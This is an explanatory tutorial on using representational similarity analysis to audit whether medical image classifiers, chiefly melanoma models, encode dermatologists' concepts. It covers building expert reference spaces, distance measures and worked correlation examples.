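# Representational similarity analysis for auditing whether vision models encode expert concepts

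## What the audit asks and the ideas it rests on

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) is a method from neuroscience for comparing two systems that respond to the same items, such as a brain and a computer model shown the same photographs. It measures whether items that are close together in one system are also close together in the other. Researchers can use RSA to audit what a vision model (a neural network that takes images as input) has learned by comparing it with a human specialist, such as a dermatologist who describes moles by their borders and colours or a pathologist who sorts tissue into types.

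A case from dermatology clearly shows the need for an audit. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) describes a test of a melanoma classifier approved as a medical device in the European market, using 23 melanomas and 107 benign moles. On ordinary images, the classifier flagged 22 of the melanomas and correctly cleared 90 of the moles. The researchers also photographed the same lesions with violet surgical pen marks on the skin. On those images, the classifier flagged all 23 melanomas but cleared only 49 of the moles.

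A common summary of accuracy, the area under the curve (AUC), would have hidden most of this. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen melanoma gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign mole, and it fell only from 0.969 to 0.922. The ink raised scores generally, so the ranking stayed mostly the same even though many moles crossed the threshold for an alarm. The paper suggests this happened because pen marks were common in the melanoma images used for training, which is a reasonable guess.

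When the researchers cropped the images down to the lesion, the classifier labeled 104 of the 107 moles benign and still identified every melanoma. So it had learned a good deal about lesions as well as about ink. A dermatologist checking whether a model has learned lesion features or something that merely accompanies them may find that it has learned both.

*Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) examined five skin classifiers by generating altered versions of images that pushed each classifier towards "benign" or "malignant". Two dermatologists, working independently and blind, recorded what differed between the versions. The classifiers relied on the pigmentation of the lesion, as dermatologists do, but also on the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph, which few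 people would think to check.

Better accuracy also does not show which features a model has learned, because it only measures how often the model is right. HealthDay's *Performance of AI, human readers compared for skin lesion diagnosis* describes a June 2026 study in JAMA Dermatology that tested models and 652 physicians on a set of 1,117 cases. ReachMD's *Limits of AI for Skin Cancer Diagnosis in Real-World Settings* (2026) reports that a modern foundation model (a large general-purpose model) matched physicians with 3 to 10 years of experience, while dermatologists with more than 10 years did better than every model.

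An expert concept is a property that specialists in a field name and use to describe or classify images. An auditor needs a list of the concepts that ought to matter, and dermatologists have several. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, used the 7-point checklist, which covers pigment network, blue-whitish veil, vascular structures, pigmentation, streaks, dots and globules, and regression structures. A dermatologist can look at a lesion and say which of these it has. A model typically outputs just a score, so the auditor has to examine its internal representations.

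### From an image to a table of distances

A vision model is a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, does arithmetic on it and passes a new list to the next layer. The first list holds the image's pixels, and the last holds the output, here a melanoma score. The list a layer produces for an image is the image's embedding at that layer. ResNet-50, a widely used image network, produces an embedding of 2,048 numbers just before its output. Training adjusted the network to compute whatever numbers helped with the task, and nobody assigned any of them to borders or veils.

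If each image's embedding had only two numbers, an auditor could plot the images as points on paper and measure the distances between them with a ruler. Points with 2,048 coordinates can't be drawn, but the same arithmetic gives the distances between them. Images with similar embeddings are closer together than images with very different ones.

The representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM) is a table of these distances, with one row and one column for each image. Each cell holds the distance between two images. The diagonal is all zeros because each image is at zero distance from itself, and the halves on either side of it mirror each other. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, describe the table as a record of which distinctions a system preserves and which it discards.

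In an invented example, lesions A and B have irregular borders, lesions C and D have regular ones, and a surgeon has drawn on the skin beside A and C. For each of the six pairs of images, the table below gives the distance an expert would assign from the borders alone and the distance in each of two imaginary models.

| Pair | Expert, by border | Model following borders | Model following ink |
|---|---|---|---|
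| A and B | 0 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| C and D | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| A and C | 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| B and D | 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| A and D | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B and C | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Only the border model's distances rise and fall with the expert's. The RSA score measures this agreement as the correlation between the off-diagonal entries of the model's RDM and those of the expert's. The last two rows don't help distinguish the models, because those pairs differ in both border and ink. If the surgeon had marked A and B instead, the ink would have matched the borders perfectly, and the two models could have produced identical tables. Much of the work in an audit goes into avoiding that situation.

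### Where the method comes from

The underlying idea is older than modern neural networks. Around 1970, the psychologist Roger Shepard proposed that mental images correspond to things in the world by preserving the similarities among those things. For example, the internal state for a square should be closer to the state for a rectangle than to the state for a green flash. An older view held that a mental image must resemble its object, but the brain state of someone seeing a square is presumably not square. Shepard's proposal avoids this problem because individual internal states don't have to resemble their objects.

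*Representational Similarity Analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) turned this into a working method for neuroscience. Neuroscientists had found it hard to relate recordings of brain activity, measurements of behaviour and computational models to one another. To compare a model with a brain scan directly, a researcher has to decide which unit of the model corresponds to which part of the scan. Comparing two people's brains, or a human's with a monkey's, raises the same problem. The paper proposed computing an RDM for each system and comparing the RDMs instead. It demonstrated the method by relating brain scans of people viewing objects to models that ranged from simple to complex. Researchers studying small artificial networks had already used similar methods, as Kieval (2022) points out in *Mapping representational mechanisms with deep neural networks*, so the method's later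 use on vision models is partly a return to studying artificial networks.

Units often can't be matched one to one, in brains or in artificial networks. Kieval goes further, arguing that because no two networks are the same, no two could share any content if single units carried it. ResNet-50 has 2,048 numbers in its last embedding and ViT-B/16, another common image model, has 768, so there is no sensible way to pair them off. Even when two copies of the same network start from different random values, corresponding units will generally end up doing different jobs. One could fit a mapping from one system to the other, but Kriegeskorte and Kievit note that this can be difficult and generally requires separate data.

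Comparing distances removes the need to pair one system's measurements with the other's, provided both systems have responded to the same items. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* measured responses to 24 objects with two kinds of brain recording and in the layers of an artificial network. Those measurements have no units in common, but each set yields a table of distances among the 24 objects, so the researchers could correlate the tables.

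An expert's checklist is a more extreme case, since it has no units, only seven entries that a dermatologist fills in. It still implies distances between lesions, which are small when the entries match and large when they differ greatly. This makes RSA attractive for auditing. However, once the auditor has reduced an embedding to a table of distances, the table no longer shows which numbers in the embedding produced them, or whether later layers use those numbers.

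### Three claims that are easy to confuse

An audit can support any of the following claims about a model and a concept, and each needs its own kind of evidence:

- A probe can read the concept from the embeddings.
- The concept shapes the distances among the embeddings.
- The model's decision depends on the concept.

A probe is a small classifier that an auditor trains on a model's embeddings without changing the model. To look for streaks, the auditor collects images that a dermatologist has labelled as having streaks or not, trains the probe on their embeddings, and tests it on new images. If it classifies them correctly, the embeddings carry information about streaks, or at least about something that goes along with streaks in those images. The probe can weight the 2,048 numbers however works best, so it may succeed even when streaks affect the embeddings only slightly. Kieval raises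 a related worry about neuroscientists who use deep networks as measuring instruments, which is that these networks extract any correlation they can, whether or not anything downstream uses the information.

For a concept to shape the distances, it has to account for a fair part of the differences between embeddings. Research on colour vision shows how this differs from a probe being able to detect the concept. Kriegeskorte and Kievit describe a study by Brouwer and Heeger, who recorded activity in two areas of the visual cortex while people looked at colours. In V1, the earlier area, responses to the same colour clustered tightly, so a classifier could tell the colours apart, but the distances between clusters did not follow how similar the colours look to people. V4, a later area, also carried information about colour, and its distances did follow perceived similarity.

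A skin model could easily be like V1. Its embeddings might differ mostly by skin tone and lighting, with streaks making a small but consistent difference. A probe for streaks would then do well, but the RSA score for streaks would be low. So a low RSA score is weak evidence that a model lacks information about a concept. Writers often say that a model "encodes" a concept without specifying whether a probe can read it or whether it shows in the distances between embeddings, so readers have to check which they tested.

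Whether a model's decision depends on a concept is a separate question. A model uses a concept if changing the concept's representation inside the model, with everything else held fixed, changes the output in the way expected for that concept. The pen-mark study came close to this test, but it varied ink instead of a lesion feature and made the change on the skin instead of inside the network. The same lesions received different scores with and without ink.

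Information can be readable and still play no part in a decision. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person deciding whether to eat an apple. Some neurons in the person's brain respond to ripeness, and the choice depends on them. Their activity spills over into a neighbouring area that has no role in processing ripeness. A probe applied to recordings from that area could read off how ripe the apple is, but silencing the area would not change which apples the person chooses. In Pohl and colleagues' terms, the neighbouring area is sensitive to ripeness without being functional.

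A classifier can encode a concept without using it. Suppose one number in the last embedding goes up whenever a lesion has streaks, but the output layer multiplies that number by zero. A probe would easily detect the streaks, but the number would have no effect on the melanoma score.

RSA examines the distances directly, but showing that the decision depends on the concept requires a further test. RSA is still a sensible place to start because it needs only images, embeddings and an expert's description of the images, and it can compare a whole set of concepts at once. Changing one concept while leaving the others alone, by contrast, is difficult. Rahman and colleagues built an image generator with a separate control for each item on the 7-point checklist, and found that even the controls that worked best also altered other items.

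### The order of steps

1. Choose the test images and the layer, and collect the model's embeddings.
2. Put the expert's concepts into a form that gives a distance between any two images.
3. Compute the two RDMs and correlate them to get the RSA score.
4. Judge the size of the score against chance and against how well experts agree among themselves.
5. Check whether something that varies along with the concept, such as ink or lighting, could have produced the same distances.
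6. Change the concept, in the images or inside the model, and see whether the output changes.

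## Turning expert knowledge into a reference space

A model's distances are computed from its embeddings, but an expert has no embeddings, so the auditor has to decide how to define the distance between two images. The result is a reference space, which represents the expert's concepts in a form that gives a distance between any two images. An auditor can build one from attribute checklists, a taxonomy of diagnoses, experts' direct judgments of similarity, or the text of their reports. These methods vary enormously in cost and can disagree about the same pair of images.

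### Attribute lists

With a checklist, the expert marks each attribute as present or absent in each test image, which gives every image a row of ones and zeros called a binary profile. Researchers already collect such data. In *Comparative Analysis of AI Models for Atypical Pigmented Facial Lesion Diagnosis*, 154 European dermatologists each assessed 20 cases, marking 14 dermoscopic patterns (patterns visible through a magnifying skin scope) as present or absent.

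The Jaccard distance compares two such profiles. It is 1 minus the number of attributes that both images have, divided by the number that at least one of them has:

Jaccard distance = 1 − (attributes in both) / (attributes in either)

If one lesion has streaks, a blue-whitish veil and regression structures, and another has only the streaks and the veil, they share two of the three attributes, so the distance between them is 1/3. Attributes that neither lesion has don't affect the distance.

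The choice of distance measure matters when most entries on a checklist are blank. Suppose two lesions each have five of the seven checklist features and share four of them. Two other lesions have one feature each, streaks in one and dots in the other. Both pairs disagree on two entries, so counting disagreements gives them the same distance. The Jaccard distance is 1/3 for the first pair and 1 for the second, which is probably closer to a dermatologist's judgment.

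The formula fails when neither image has any of the attributes, because it then divides zero by zero. The auditor has to pick a value for the distance, usually zero. If 60 of 100 test images are moles with none of the attributes, that choice sets 1,770 of the 4,950 pairwise distances.

Some attributes, such as border irregularity, are graded. The usual measure for graded scores is the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences on each attribute. Two lesions that differ by 3 points on border irregularity and 4 points on pigmentation are 5 apart. The result depends on the units, and a diameter in millimetres can easily outweigh a border score that runs from 0 to 3, so auditors usually rescale each attribute to have the same spread.

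*Perceiving material qualities from moving contours* (2026), a study of how people recognise materials, used a different distance for graded ratings, calculated as 1 minus the rank correlation between two items' ratings. This distance ignores the overall level of the ratings, so a lesion with mild versions of every feature and a lesion with severe versions would be at zero distance if their features ranked in the same order of strength. It would therefore be a poor choice for an audit where severity matters.

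Dermatology has ready-made checklists, but other fields may need to create their own. *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Outperform Feature-Based But Not Categorical Models* (Jozwik, Kriegeskorte and colleagues, 2017) shows one way to do this, using 92 photographs of people, animals and everyday objects. Fifteen people wrote down 212 visual features and 197 categories, and another 14 judged which applied to each image. To avoid counting the same property once for each of its names, the researchers then merged labels that nearly always occurred together, which left 120 features and 114 categories.

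### Taxonomies

A taxonomy arranges categories in a tree, and the distance between two images is the number of links on the path between their categories. In an invented tree, skin lesions divide into melanocytic lesions, which arise from pigment cells, and keratinocytic lesions, which arise from the main cells of the outer skin. Melanocytic lesions divide into benign moles and melanomas, and melanomas into nodular melanoma and lentigo maligna melanoma. Squamous cell carcinoma sits directly under the keratinocytic branch.

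| Pair of diagnoses | Path length |
|---|---|
| Two nodular melanomas | 0 |
| Nodular melanoma and lentigo maligna melanoma | 2 |
| Nodular melanoma and benign mole | 3 |
| Nodular melanoma and squamous cell carcinoma | 5 |

Counting the links between diagnoses in a diagnostic tree gives the easiest reference to build if the images already have diagnoses, because it needs no new expert work. However, every link counts the same, so adding a level to one branch makes the lesions there more distant even though the lesions haven't changed. The tree also treats all images with the same diagnosis as identical.

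A more serious problem is that related diseases needn't look alike, and unrelated ones can. In *Categorization-driven perceptual learning changes perceived similarity*, Jacoby and Kellman (2026) trained psychology students to recognise ten kinds of skin lesion. When pairing images from different categories, Jacoby and Kellman favoured lesions that people were known to confuse, such as warts and nodular melanomas. Those two would be far apart in most taxonomies of disease. A model that put them close together would score worse against the taxonomy, though it might represent their appearance quite well.

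For everyday objects, categories seem to be a good guide to perceived similarity. Jozwik and colleagues found that category labels predicted people's similarity judgments better than any layer of two image networks. Fifteen of the 16 participants said they had grouped the objects by category, although nobody had told them to. It's unclear whether specialists looking at 100 skin lesions would do the same.

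### Direct judgments of similarity

An auditor can avoid choosing attributes or categories by asking experts how similar each pair of images is, but this requires many judgments. A set of n images contains n(n−1)/2 pairs, so 100 images make 4,950 pairs and 1,000 make 499,500. At ten seconds a pair, one expert would need nearly 14 hours for the smaller set and about 1,390 hours for the larger.

| What the expert does | Judgments for 100 images | Judgments for 1,000 images |
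|---|---|---|
| Gives each image one diagnosis | 100 | 1,000 |
| Scores each image on seven attributes | 700 | 7,000 |
| Rates every pair once | 4,950 | 499,500 |
| Picks the odd one out of every triplet | 161,700 | 166,167,000 |

Researchers who use pairwise ratings therefore work with few images or leave most pairs out. Hegdé (2020), in *Deep learning can be used to train naïve, nonprofessional observers*, calculated that rating every pair of 32 mammogram images twice would take 992 trials per person, and so tested four images at a time. In *Analysis of perceived similarity between pairs of microcalcification clusters in mammograms* (2014), breast radiologists rated 1,000 pairs drawn from 222 cases, about 4% of the 24,531 possible pairs. The researchers chose the pairs using measured image features and a preliminary reader study, so the sample was not random.

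In an odd-one-out task, participants see three images and pick the one that fits least well. *From photos to sketches*, a study of object recognition, took all the trials in which two objects appeared together and used the proportion in which people picked the third object as the pair's similarity. Subtracting that proportion from 1 gives a distance. Participants don't have to use a numerical scale consistently over hundreds of trials, but covering every triplet is impractical even for 100 images, so researchers have to sample triplets.

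In a related task, experts see a reference image and two candidates and choose the candidate closer to the reference. In *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*, Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) had two radiologists do this with chest X-rays, judging clinical similarity. A model can do the same task by choosing the candidate whose embedding is closer to the reference image's, but no model in the study agreed with the radiologists significantly more often than chance.

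Spatial arrangement gets many distances from each trial. Jozwik and colleagues asked people to drag images around a circular area on a screen, putting similar ones close together. The first trial showed all 92 images, and later trials showed smaller groups for which the evidence was still weak. In one hour, participants completed 22 arrangements on average, enough to estimate all 4,186 distances. A flat screen limits what people can express. For example, four lesions that are all equally different can't be placed at equal distances on a plane. Rearranging smaller groups reduces this problem because the errors vary from one group to the next.

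Combining rating and ranking can also help. In *Comparative analysis of data collection methods for individualized modeling* (2013), six observers judged breast masses by rating, stating preferences, or a mixture of rating and ranking. The mixed method predicted each observer's opinions more accurately and took about the same time or less.

The wording of the question also affects the reference. Hegdé asked how different two mammograms looked, while Bart and Hegdé (2018), in *Deep Synthesis of Realistic Medical Images*, asked how similar they were diagnostically. Two tumours can look quite different and still have the same diagnosis, so an auditor interested in clinical concepts should probably ask about diagnostic similarity.

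### Embeddings of expert text

Hospitals already hold millions of radiology reports, which describe images in writing. A language model can turn each report into an embedding, and the distance between two images can then be measured as the distance between their reports' embeddings. A common choice is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, which is zero when they point in the same direction. Once the reports exist, this takes almost no extra work per image.

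But distance between texts may not match clinical similarity. *Mind the Rarities* (2026) tested two automatic measures against three dermatologists, who chose the more similar disease from each pair. A measure based on DermLIP, a dermatology model, agreed with the dermatologists 78.0% of the time. BERT Score, a general-purpose text measure, agreed 52.7% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. When the dermatologists rated similarity on a 7-point scale for 50 cases, even the DermLIP measure had a rank correlation of only 0.35 with their ratings.

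Specialised training doesn't reliably bring a text model's distances closer to human judgments. *QureRadEmbed* (2026) adapted a text model to radiology and compared its distances with human judgments using Kendall's tau, which measures how closely two rankings agree. When the human judgment was a count of clinically significant errors in reports, the adaptation raised tau from 0.207 to 0.336. GREEN, a metric designed to assess such errors, reached 0.445. But when people rated the similarity of sentences, the same adaptation lowered tau from 0.428 to 0.246. An auditor would therefore need to test a text model on the kind of similarity the audit concerns.

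Reports also contain only what the radiologist chose to write. If a report doesn't mention an enlarged heart, the heart may have been normal, or the radiologist may have been answering a question about a broken rib. Differences in reporting style between hospitals can affect the distances.

Links between publications can also provide similarity data with little effort. *A dataset of clinically similar image pairs from citation-linked case reports* (2026) assumes that when one case report cites another, their images may be similar. A medical physicist and a resident physician checked 163 of the resulting pairs and agreed that 147 matched in imaging method, anatomy and diagnosis. The links identify some similar pairs but don't show how far apart the remaining images are. They would be more useful for checking a reference space than for building one, since linked images should be closer in it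 than random pairs.

### When a network helps to build the reference

Scoring 1,000 images on seven attributes takes 7,000 judgments. This is far fewer than the 499,500 needed to compare every pair, but it still requires a lot of specialist time. An auditor can reduce that time by having experts rate a few hundred images, then training a network on those ratings to predict the rest. A network can also learn to predict pairwise similarity directly.

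How well this works can depend heavily on the attribute. *Prospective assessment of breast lesions AI classification model* tested a network that describes breast lesions in ultrasound using BI-RADS, a standard vocabulary for breast imaging. On 292 lesions, it matched experienced radiologists 93% of the time for shape and 84% for margin, but 69% for the pattern of internal echoes and only 31% for calcification. The network's shape scores might be acceptable in a reference, but its calcification scores would reflect little of what the radiologists saw.

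Some researchers leave out the experts. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) scored chest X-rays on about 10,000 English words using CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches text. This lets researchers search for concepts that nobody thought to put on a checklist. But the scores reflect CLIP's associations, and no radiologist has confirmed them.

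Using a network in this way makes the audit partly circular, because the RSA score then partly compares the model with another network rather than with an expert. If both networks learned from images in which surgeons had marked the melanomas with ink, both might place inked lesions close together. The score would then rise even though no dermatologist considers ink a feature of melanoma.

The reference and the audited model can overlap more than is apparent. As Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues note, the image encoder of LLaVA-Med, a medical model, has the same weights as a version of CLIP. Auditing LLaVA-Med against concept scores from that version would amount to comparing the encoder with itself. References made from text can have the same problem. The seven text models that the study used on radiology reports include the text encoders of BiomedCLIP and CONCH, whose developers trained them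 to match images with text. If an auditor used BiomedCLIP's text encoder to build the reference for its image encoder, a high score would partly show that this training had worked.

Even diagnoses may depend partly on a neural network. The skin images that Jacoby and Kellman used came from a database whose labels had been checked by a combination of dermatologists, imaging specialists and AI systems.

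The best protection is to have experts rate a separate set of images that were not used to train the network. The auditor can then measure how closely the network's predicted distances match the experts' own, and repeat the audit on those images using only the human ratings. If the model's score drops sharply, the network was probably contributing some of the agreement. It also helps to choose a network that has different training data from the model and shares no weights with it, though two unrelated networks can still learn the same shortcut.

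### Whether experts share one space

All of this assumes that experts share a representational space that can be reconstructed. Hegdé and Bart (2019) tested this assumption in *Do different radiologists perceive medical images the same way?* They showed 26 practising radiologists pairs of mammograms from a common set, and the radiologists used an on-screen slider to report how different the two images looked. The researchers built an RDM for each radiologist and found no statistically significant difference between radiologists (p > 0.05). Every radiologist's RDM also followed the diagnostic information in the images better than chance (p < 0.05 for each).

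This is encouraging, but failing to find a difference is weaker evidence than showing that the RDMs are the same. A test on a small number of images can easily miss real disagreements. The earlier study by Bart and Hegdé also found no significant difference among its twelve mammography specialists, but it used eight images, four of which were synthetic copies of the other four. Almost anyone would rate a copy as similar to its original, so some of the agreement came from the study's design.

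Disagreements are easier to see with more varied images. In *Analysis of perceived similarity between pairs of microcalcification clusters in mammograms*, radiologists rated 1,000 pairs, and their ratings correlated only moderately with one another. The study also measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between the images that different readers would pick as most similar to a given case. The overlap ranged from 0.45 to 0.64 for individual readers and from 0.59 to 0.78 for averages over groups of readers. Cabitza et al. (2024) report that people diagnosing spinal fractures also differed in which cases they considered similar.

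The expert space is usually an average over particular experts. Averaging works well if they see roughly the same thing and differ through inattention or uneven use of the scale, but badly if they form groups that judge by different criteria. If half of the radiologists judged calcifications by shape and half by how they were spread through the breast, the average would represent neither group. The auditor should therefore keep each expert's RDM and look for such groups before averaging. The auditor will also need the individual RDMs later to estimate the noise ceiling, the highest score that any model could reach given the experts' disagreements.

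Laypeople would be cheaper to recruit than specialists, but they would probably produce a different space, because training affects what people see as similar. Hegdé taught people with no medical background to detect cancer in mammograms and then had four of them rate the similarity of image pairs. One participant rated cancerous and benign images as very different even though they were physically quite similar. Jacoby and Kellman likewise found that learning to classify skin lesions changed how similar people thought the lesions were.

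### Choosing attributes and weights

With an attribute list, the auditor's choices can change the result as much as the experts' answers do. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2024) warn in their survey of interpretable medical models, *Self-eXplainable AI for Medical Image Analysis*, that clinically defined features require extensive expertise and can be subjective. If the auditor leaves out an attribute, images that differ only in that attribute are identical in the reference space. A model that separates them then scores lower, even when a dermatologist would separate them too.

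The mix of test images also gives some attributes more influence than others. A binary attribute present in k of n images separates k(n−k) pairs. In a set of 100 images, an attribute present in 50 separates 2,500 pairs, while one present in 5 separates 475. A rare but alarming sign may therefore hardly affect the expert RDM. The auditor can include more images that show the sign or give the sign a larger weight.

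Weights are easiest to handle with squared Euclidean distances, because the full distance is then just a weighted sum over the attributes:

squared distance = w₁(difference on attribute 1)² + w₂(difference on attribute 2)² + ...

Weighting all features equally is itself a choice. The 7-point checklist instead gives two points each to an atypical pigment network, a blue-whitish veil and atypical vascular structures, and one point to each of the other features. But these points are meant to help detect melanoma and may not reflect how similar two lesions look to a dermatologist.

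Another option is to estimate the weights from experts' similarity judgments. Jozwik and colleagues did this for everyday objects, fitting the weights on 84 of their 92 images and testing the predictions on the other eight, then repeating this with different images held out. An auditor could collect direct judgments for a small set of lesions, fit the weights and apply them to a larger set. Fitting the weights to the model's distances would be a mistake if the aim is to test the model against a fixed expert standard, because it would adjust the standard to suit the model.

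An audit can also build a separate RDM for each attribute. For streaks, the distance would be 0 if two lesions both have streaks or both lack them, and 1 otherwise. Separate RDMs make the result easier to interpret, since a good score for the whole checklist could come almost entirely from pigmentation. But a single concept can score low even when a probe can easily decode it. The whole-checklist RDM is better for testing whether the model organises lesions broadly as dermatologists do, and the separate RDMs help show which attributes are responsible. Reporting both takes little extra work because the same expert scores produce all of them.

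No choice of weights will help if experts respond to things they can't name. Jacoby and Kellman cite research suggesting that skill in diagnosing skin lesions depends more on recognising patterns than on explicit rules. In *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer*, 23 breast specialists saw each of 200 mammograms for half a second and rated how abnormal it seemed. Some images came from women who later developed cancer but had no visible signs of it at the time. As the study's full title says, radiologists can detect something before overt signs appear, and a checklist of visible signs would miss it.

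Direct similarity judgments can capture some of this, because the expert doesn't have to explain them. *Perceiving material qualities from moving contours* had some participants rate materials on named attributes and others make similarity choices about the same materials without verbal labels. An auditor could do the same with a few dozen lesions. If dermatologists consistently judge two lesions to be different when their checklist entries match, the list is missing something, and a model that separates those lesions may be right to do so.

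## Computing the agreement score

The reference space gives the auditor an expert distance for every pair of test images. The auditor then computes the model's distances for the same pairs and correlates the two sets, which takes only a few lines of code. The auditor's choices of images, layer, distance measure and correlation measure can each change the score.

### Images, layer and pooling

The test images determine which distinctions the score depends on. If half are ordinary moles and half are advanced melanomas, a model that separates those two groups will score fairly well however it treats streaks or dots. Near-duplicates, such as two photographs of one lesion, also raise the score of almost any model. Schütt notes in *Statistical inference on representational geometries* that RDMs tend to correlate positively even for very different systems, because images that are physically very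 similar are usually close together in all of them. An audit should therefore normally include only one photograph per lesion. It should also include enough variety within each diagnosis for the concepts to differ between images.

The auditor should prepare the images as the clinic would, with the same cropping and resolution, because preparation also affects the distances. *MOSAIC* (Chanda and Madiraju, 2026) compared pathology models with one another at several magnifications. The average RSA score between two models fell from 0.490 at 5× magnification to 0.396 at 20× on slides from one cancer collection, and from 0.530 to 0.485 on slides from another.

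The usual default layer is the last embedding before the output, since the output layer works directly from it. Earlier layers are also worth checking, because a network can represent a concept halfway through and discard it later. Networks differ in their number of layers, so Chanda and Madiraju describe layers by relative depth from 0 to 1, which puts both layer 6 of 12 and layer 12 of 24 at 0.5. An auditor who tries twelve layers and reports only the highest score will overstate the agreement. It's better to choose the layer beforehand or report all twelve scores.

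Many layers produce a grid of embeddings, one for each region of the image. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the last convolutional stage of ResNet-50 gives 49 regions with 2,048 numbers each, or 100,352 numbers. The auditor can keep all of them, but then the same mole may have very different embeddings when photographed off-centre and in the middle. Pooling, or averaging over the regions, mostly removes this effect and gives the usual embedding of 2,048 numbers, but it also dilutes small features. If a cluster of dots affects two of the 49 regions, those regions have only about 4% of the weight in the average.

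Transformers such as ViT-B/16 have an embedding for each image patch and usually an extra one, the class token, that collects information from the patches. An auditor can also use the class token to compute the score, and should do so when interested in the classifier's decisions if its output depends only on that token.

### Distances between embeddings

For two embeddings x and y, the three common distances are:

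Euclidean distance = √Σ(xₖ − yₖ)²

Cosine distance = 1 − Σxₖyₖ / (√Σxₖ² × √Σyₖ²)

Correlation distance = the cosine distance after subtracting from each embedding the mean of its own numbers

Three invented embeddings show how these differ. P is (1, 2, 3). Q is P doubled, or (2, 4, 6), and R is P with 10 added to every number, or (11, 12, 13).

| Pair | Euclidean | Cosine | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
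| P and Q | 3.7 | 0 | 0 |
| P and R | 17.3 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Q and R | 13.9 | 0.05 | 0 |

Cosine distance ignores the overall size of an embedding, and correlation distance also ignores its average level. Ignoring size is useful if it mostly reflects something like image contrast. But a melanoma score is typically a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers, so doubling them all would change the score. In that case, Euclidean distance retains size information that affects the model's output and that cosine distance discards.

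The choice between Euclidean and cosine distance hardly matters for some models. CLIP and its relatives scale embeddings to length 1 before comparing them. The squared Euclidean distance between two such embeddings is twice their cosine distance, so both distances rank the pairs of images in the same order.

Correlation distance is common in brain research, where the average level of activity often reflects how it was measured. It makes less sense for a network, whose embedding values needn't share a scale. It is also unreliable when images produce almost no response, because it rescales the tiny variations in nearly flat embeddings and can make two similar ones look very different.

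As with graded attributes, the auditor may first rescale each of the 2,048 numbers to have the same spread across images. But rescaling gives numbers that barely vary, and may have little effect in the network, as much influence as the others. Subtracting the average embedding of the whole test set does not change Euclidean distances but can change cosine distances a lot. If all the embeddings share a large common component, every cosine distance is close to zero until the auditor removes that component.

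Neuroscientists have to correct for noise, which makes distances between brain recordings too large on average. A trained network with fixed weights gives the same embedding each time it processes an image, so an audit can normally skip this correction.

### The correlation, worked through for four lesions

From each RDM the auditor takes only the entries above the diagonal, one for each pair of images. The RSA score is their correlation:

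RSA score = Σ(m − m̄)(e − ē) / √(Σ(m − m̄)² × Σ(e − ē)²)

Here m is the model's value for a pair, e is the expert's value for the same pair, m̄ and ē are the averages, and each sum runs over all pairs. The formula gives Pearson's correlation if m and e are the distances themselves, and Spearman's if they are the ranks of the distances.

Suppose a dermatologist marks three attributes in four lesions: streaks, a blue-whitish veil and regression structures. Lesion A has the profile 110, meaning streaks and a veil but no regression structures. B is 100, C is 011 and D is 001. The Jaccard distance, which the auditor chose for the reference space, gives the expert's column below. The model's distances are invented round numbers. (Real Euclidean distances could not put B and C 0.9 apart when A is 0.2 from B and 0.5 from C, but the ranks work the same way.)

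| Pair | Expert's distance | Expert's rank | Model's distance | Model's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1 |
| AC | 0.67 | 3 | 0.5 | 3 |
| AD | 1 | 5 | 0.7 | 5 |
| BC | 1 | 5 | 0.9 | 6 |
| BD | 1 | 5 | 0.6 | 4 |
| CD | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 2 |

AB and CD tie for the two lowest expert distances, so each gets the average of ranks 1 and 2. AD, BC and BD share ranks 4, 5 and 6, so each gets 5. The average rank is 3.5 in both columns. Subtracting it and multiplying the model's deviation by the expert's for each pair gives 5, 0.25, 2.25, 3.75, 0.75 and 3, which add up to 15. The squared deviations add up to 15 for the expert and 17.5 for the model. The score is therefore

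15 / √(15 × 17.5) = 0.93

The score is below 1 only because the expert's distances for AD, BC and BD are tied and the model's aren't. Wherever the expert's distances differ, the model's differ in the same direction, so 0.93 is the highest Spearman correlation that any model with six different distances could have reached here.

With only six pairs, changing one distance can change the score a lot. If the model's distance between A and D had been 0.1 instead of 0.7, the score would have been 0.37 instead of 0.93. A significance test can estimate how likely a score as high as 0.93 would be by chance with only four lesions.

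Including the diagonal would have inflated the agreement. Pearson's correlation for these lesions is 0.91 without the diagonal and 0.95 with it, because both tables have the same four zeros there. Those zeros would produce a positive correlation even if the model's distances were unrelated to the expert's.

### Spearman, Pearson or Kendall

Pearson's correlation assumes a linear relationship between the model's distances and the expert's. There's rarely a reason to expect this when the expert's distances come from a checklist. A Jaccard distance of 1 means only that two lesions have no attributes in common, and nobody knows how much farther apart the model should place them than two lesions at a distance of 0.67. Spearman's correlation depends only on the order of the distances. Squaring all the model's distances in the example would lower Pearson's correlation from 0.91 to 0.85 but leave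 Spearman's at 0.93.

Kendall's tau also uses only the order. It compares every two distances and checks whether the same one is larger for the model and the expert. Six distances make 15 comparisons. The expert's distances are tied in four of them, and the model's distances have the same order as the expert's in the other 11. The tau-a version divides the agreements minus the disagreements by all 15 comparisons, giving 0.73. The tau-b version adjusts for the ties and gives 0.86.

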